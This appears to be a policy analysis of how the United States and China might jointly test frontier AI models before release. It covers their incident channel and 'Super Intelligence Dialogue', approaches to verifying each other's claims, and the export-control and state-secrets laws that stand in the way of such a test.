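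Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to create the channel. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Model testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not propose that the two governments test each other's models, and they could compare methods without giving each other access to unreleased ones.

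Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main AI result Bessent described afterwards was an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not specify them. Neither account mentions an arrangement for testing models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

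States A and B would need an incident channel of this kind before testing agents. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would be of little use if its staff had orders to wait. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

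China also has no obvious counterpart to AISI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists ministries, security services, the military and a network of technical bodies that all have a stake in AI risk, but finds that Beijing lacks an evaluator with clear authority over frontier models. It predicts that flexible arrangements will emerge over at least one or two years, possibly including direct channels between technical evaluators. If several bodies in state B were competing to be the evaluator, state A might not know whose approval would count.

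In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued on 24 November that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. On the same day the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors from the United States, China and Europe. It examines how the United States and China could turn broad goals into claims by one that the other can check, and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

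The test between A and B could use oversight, proof and infrastructure, in the ordinary sense of those words. Inspectors could watch the company load its model (oversight), a cryptographic demonstration could show that an agreed program had produced the score (proof), and chips or data centres could be built to report what they are running (infrastructure). Shih and colleagues caution that the available mechanisms differ in maturity and that practical versions need more research and testing, with governments and companies involved. The paper is most useful as evidence that researchers from both countries can agree on a common vocabulary, which the European data centres also needed before they could negotiate.

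### Laws that stand in the way

Even if both governments wanted a test, their existing laws could prevent it. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreigners from using either model. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a rule would stop a foreign institute from asking even harmless questions through an enclave, because it bans using the model as well as copying its weights.

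Moving the test to the United States would not necessarily avoid export controls. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A Chinese evaluator who inspected a model's internals in a supervised room in California could therefore need the same kind of licence as one who received the information in Beijing.

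Encryption solves only part of this problem. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending certain encrypted technology abroad does not count as an export, but the technology must stay encrypted all the way to its recipient, and the sender may not deliberately store it in countries including China and Russia. A hardware enclave has to decrypt the weights inside the chip to run the model. The exemption was not written for a recipient who can use the model but cannot read its weights, so the two governments should agree in writing whether the exemption covers this case before any company relies on it.

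Chip controls could affect the choice of host. AsiaOne reports that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get, and only under licence. Pour Demain used the H200 for its white-box trial, so China could in principle host a similar test. But on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on data centres abroad where Chinese organisations rent computing power. If states A and B were the United States and China, the Chinese institute's use of a machine in state C might therefore need American approval.

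China has legal barriers too. It broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, and its revised state-secrets law took effect in May 2024. A Chinese company that showed an unreleased model to American officials would want written assurance that prosecutors would not treat the model as protected information. Employees in either country would want similar assurance about classified test questions, because loading them onto a machine abroad might be a crime even if the encryption worked perfectly.

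As with health data, the two governments would need to write an exception into their laws. The exception should name the permitted test, the model, the staff and the results that may leave the enclave, and limit either side's power to withdraw it during a test. The White House stopped AISI's early access without a new law.

### The case on each side

American opponents mainly fear losing the US lead in AI. Trump has argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". Opponents can also point to alleged copying. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of malicious distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

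An enclave that released only one score would answer much of the objection about copying, but not the one about competition. China could still learn from that score how far ahead an American company was, and could use a more detailed score to decide where to concentrate its own research.

Chinese critics see American safety proposals as a way to hold their country back. The Chinese government accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slowdown in AI development, he also wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China. The Chinese foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his remarks a Cold War playbook. Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious of a proposal to cooperate with China on safety while slowing its progress.

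Yet Amodei also argued that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries increasingly needed to work together. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident channel requires only an admission of shared weaknesses, not strategic trust. That argument is weaker for testing, because a useful test has to reveal something about a model, which an alert can mostly avoid.

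Chinese supporters of outside testing also make a technical case. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong proposes rigorously testing models for dangerous abilities before release. She argues that cryptography can already prove that an event happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is right in principle, but such proofs still require a lot of computation for large models.

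Western researchers have reached similar conclusions about some kinds of cooperation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would require major investment in equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification research and shared testing protocols are suitable areas for rivals to work on together. Either is a safer place to start than testing an unreleased model, because the two sides can use public models and invented questions.

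The companies that own the models are largely absent from the official talks. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element and that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. The White House could interrupt AISI's access by asking two companies to wait, but to give a Chinese institute access, it would have to persuade or compel those companies to admit a government whose citizens they do not accept as ordinary customers.
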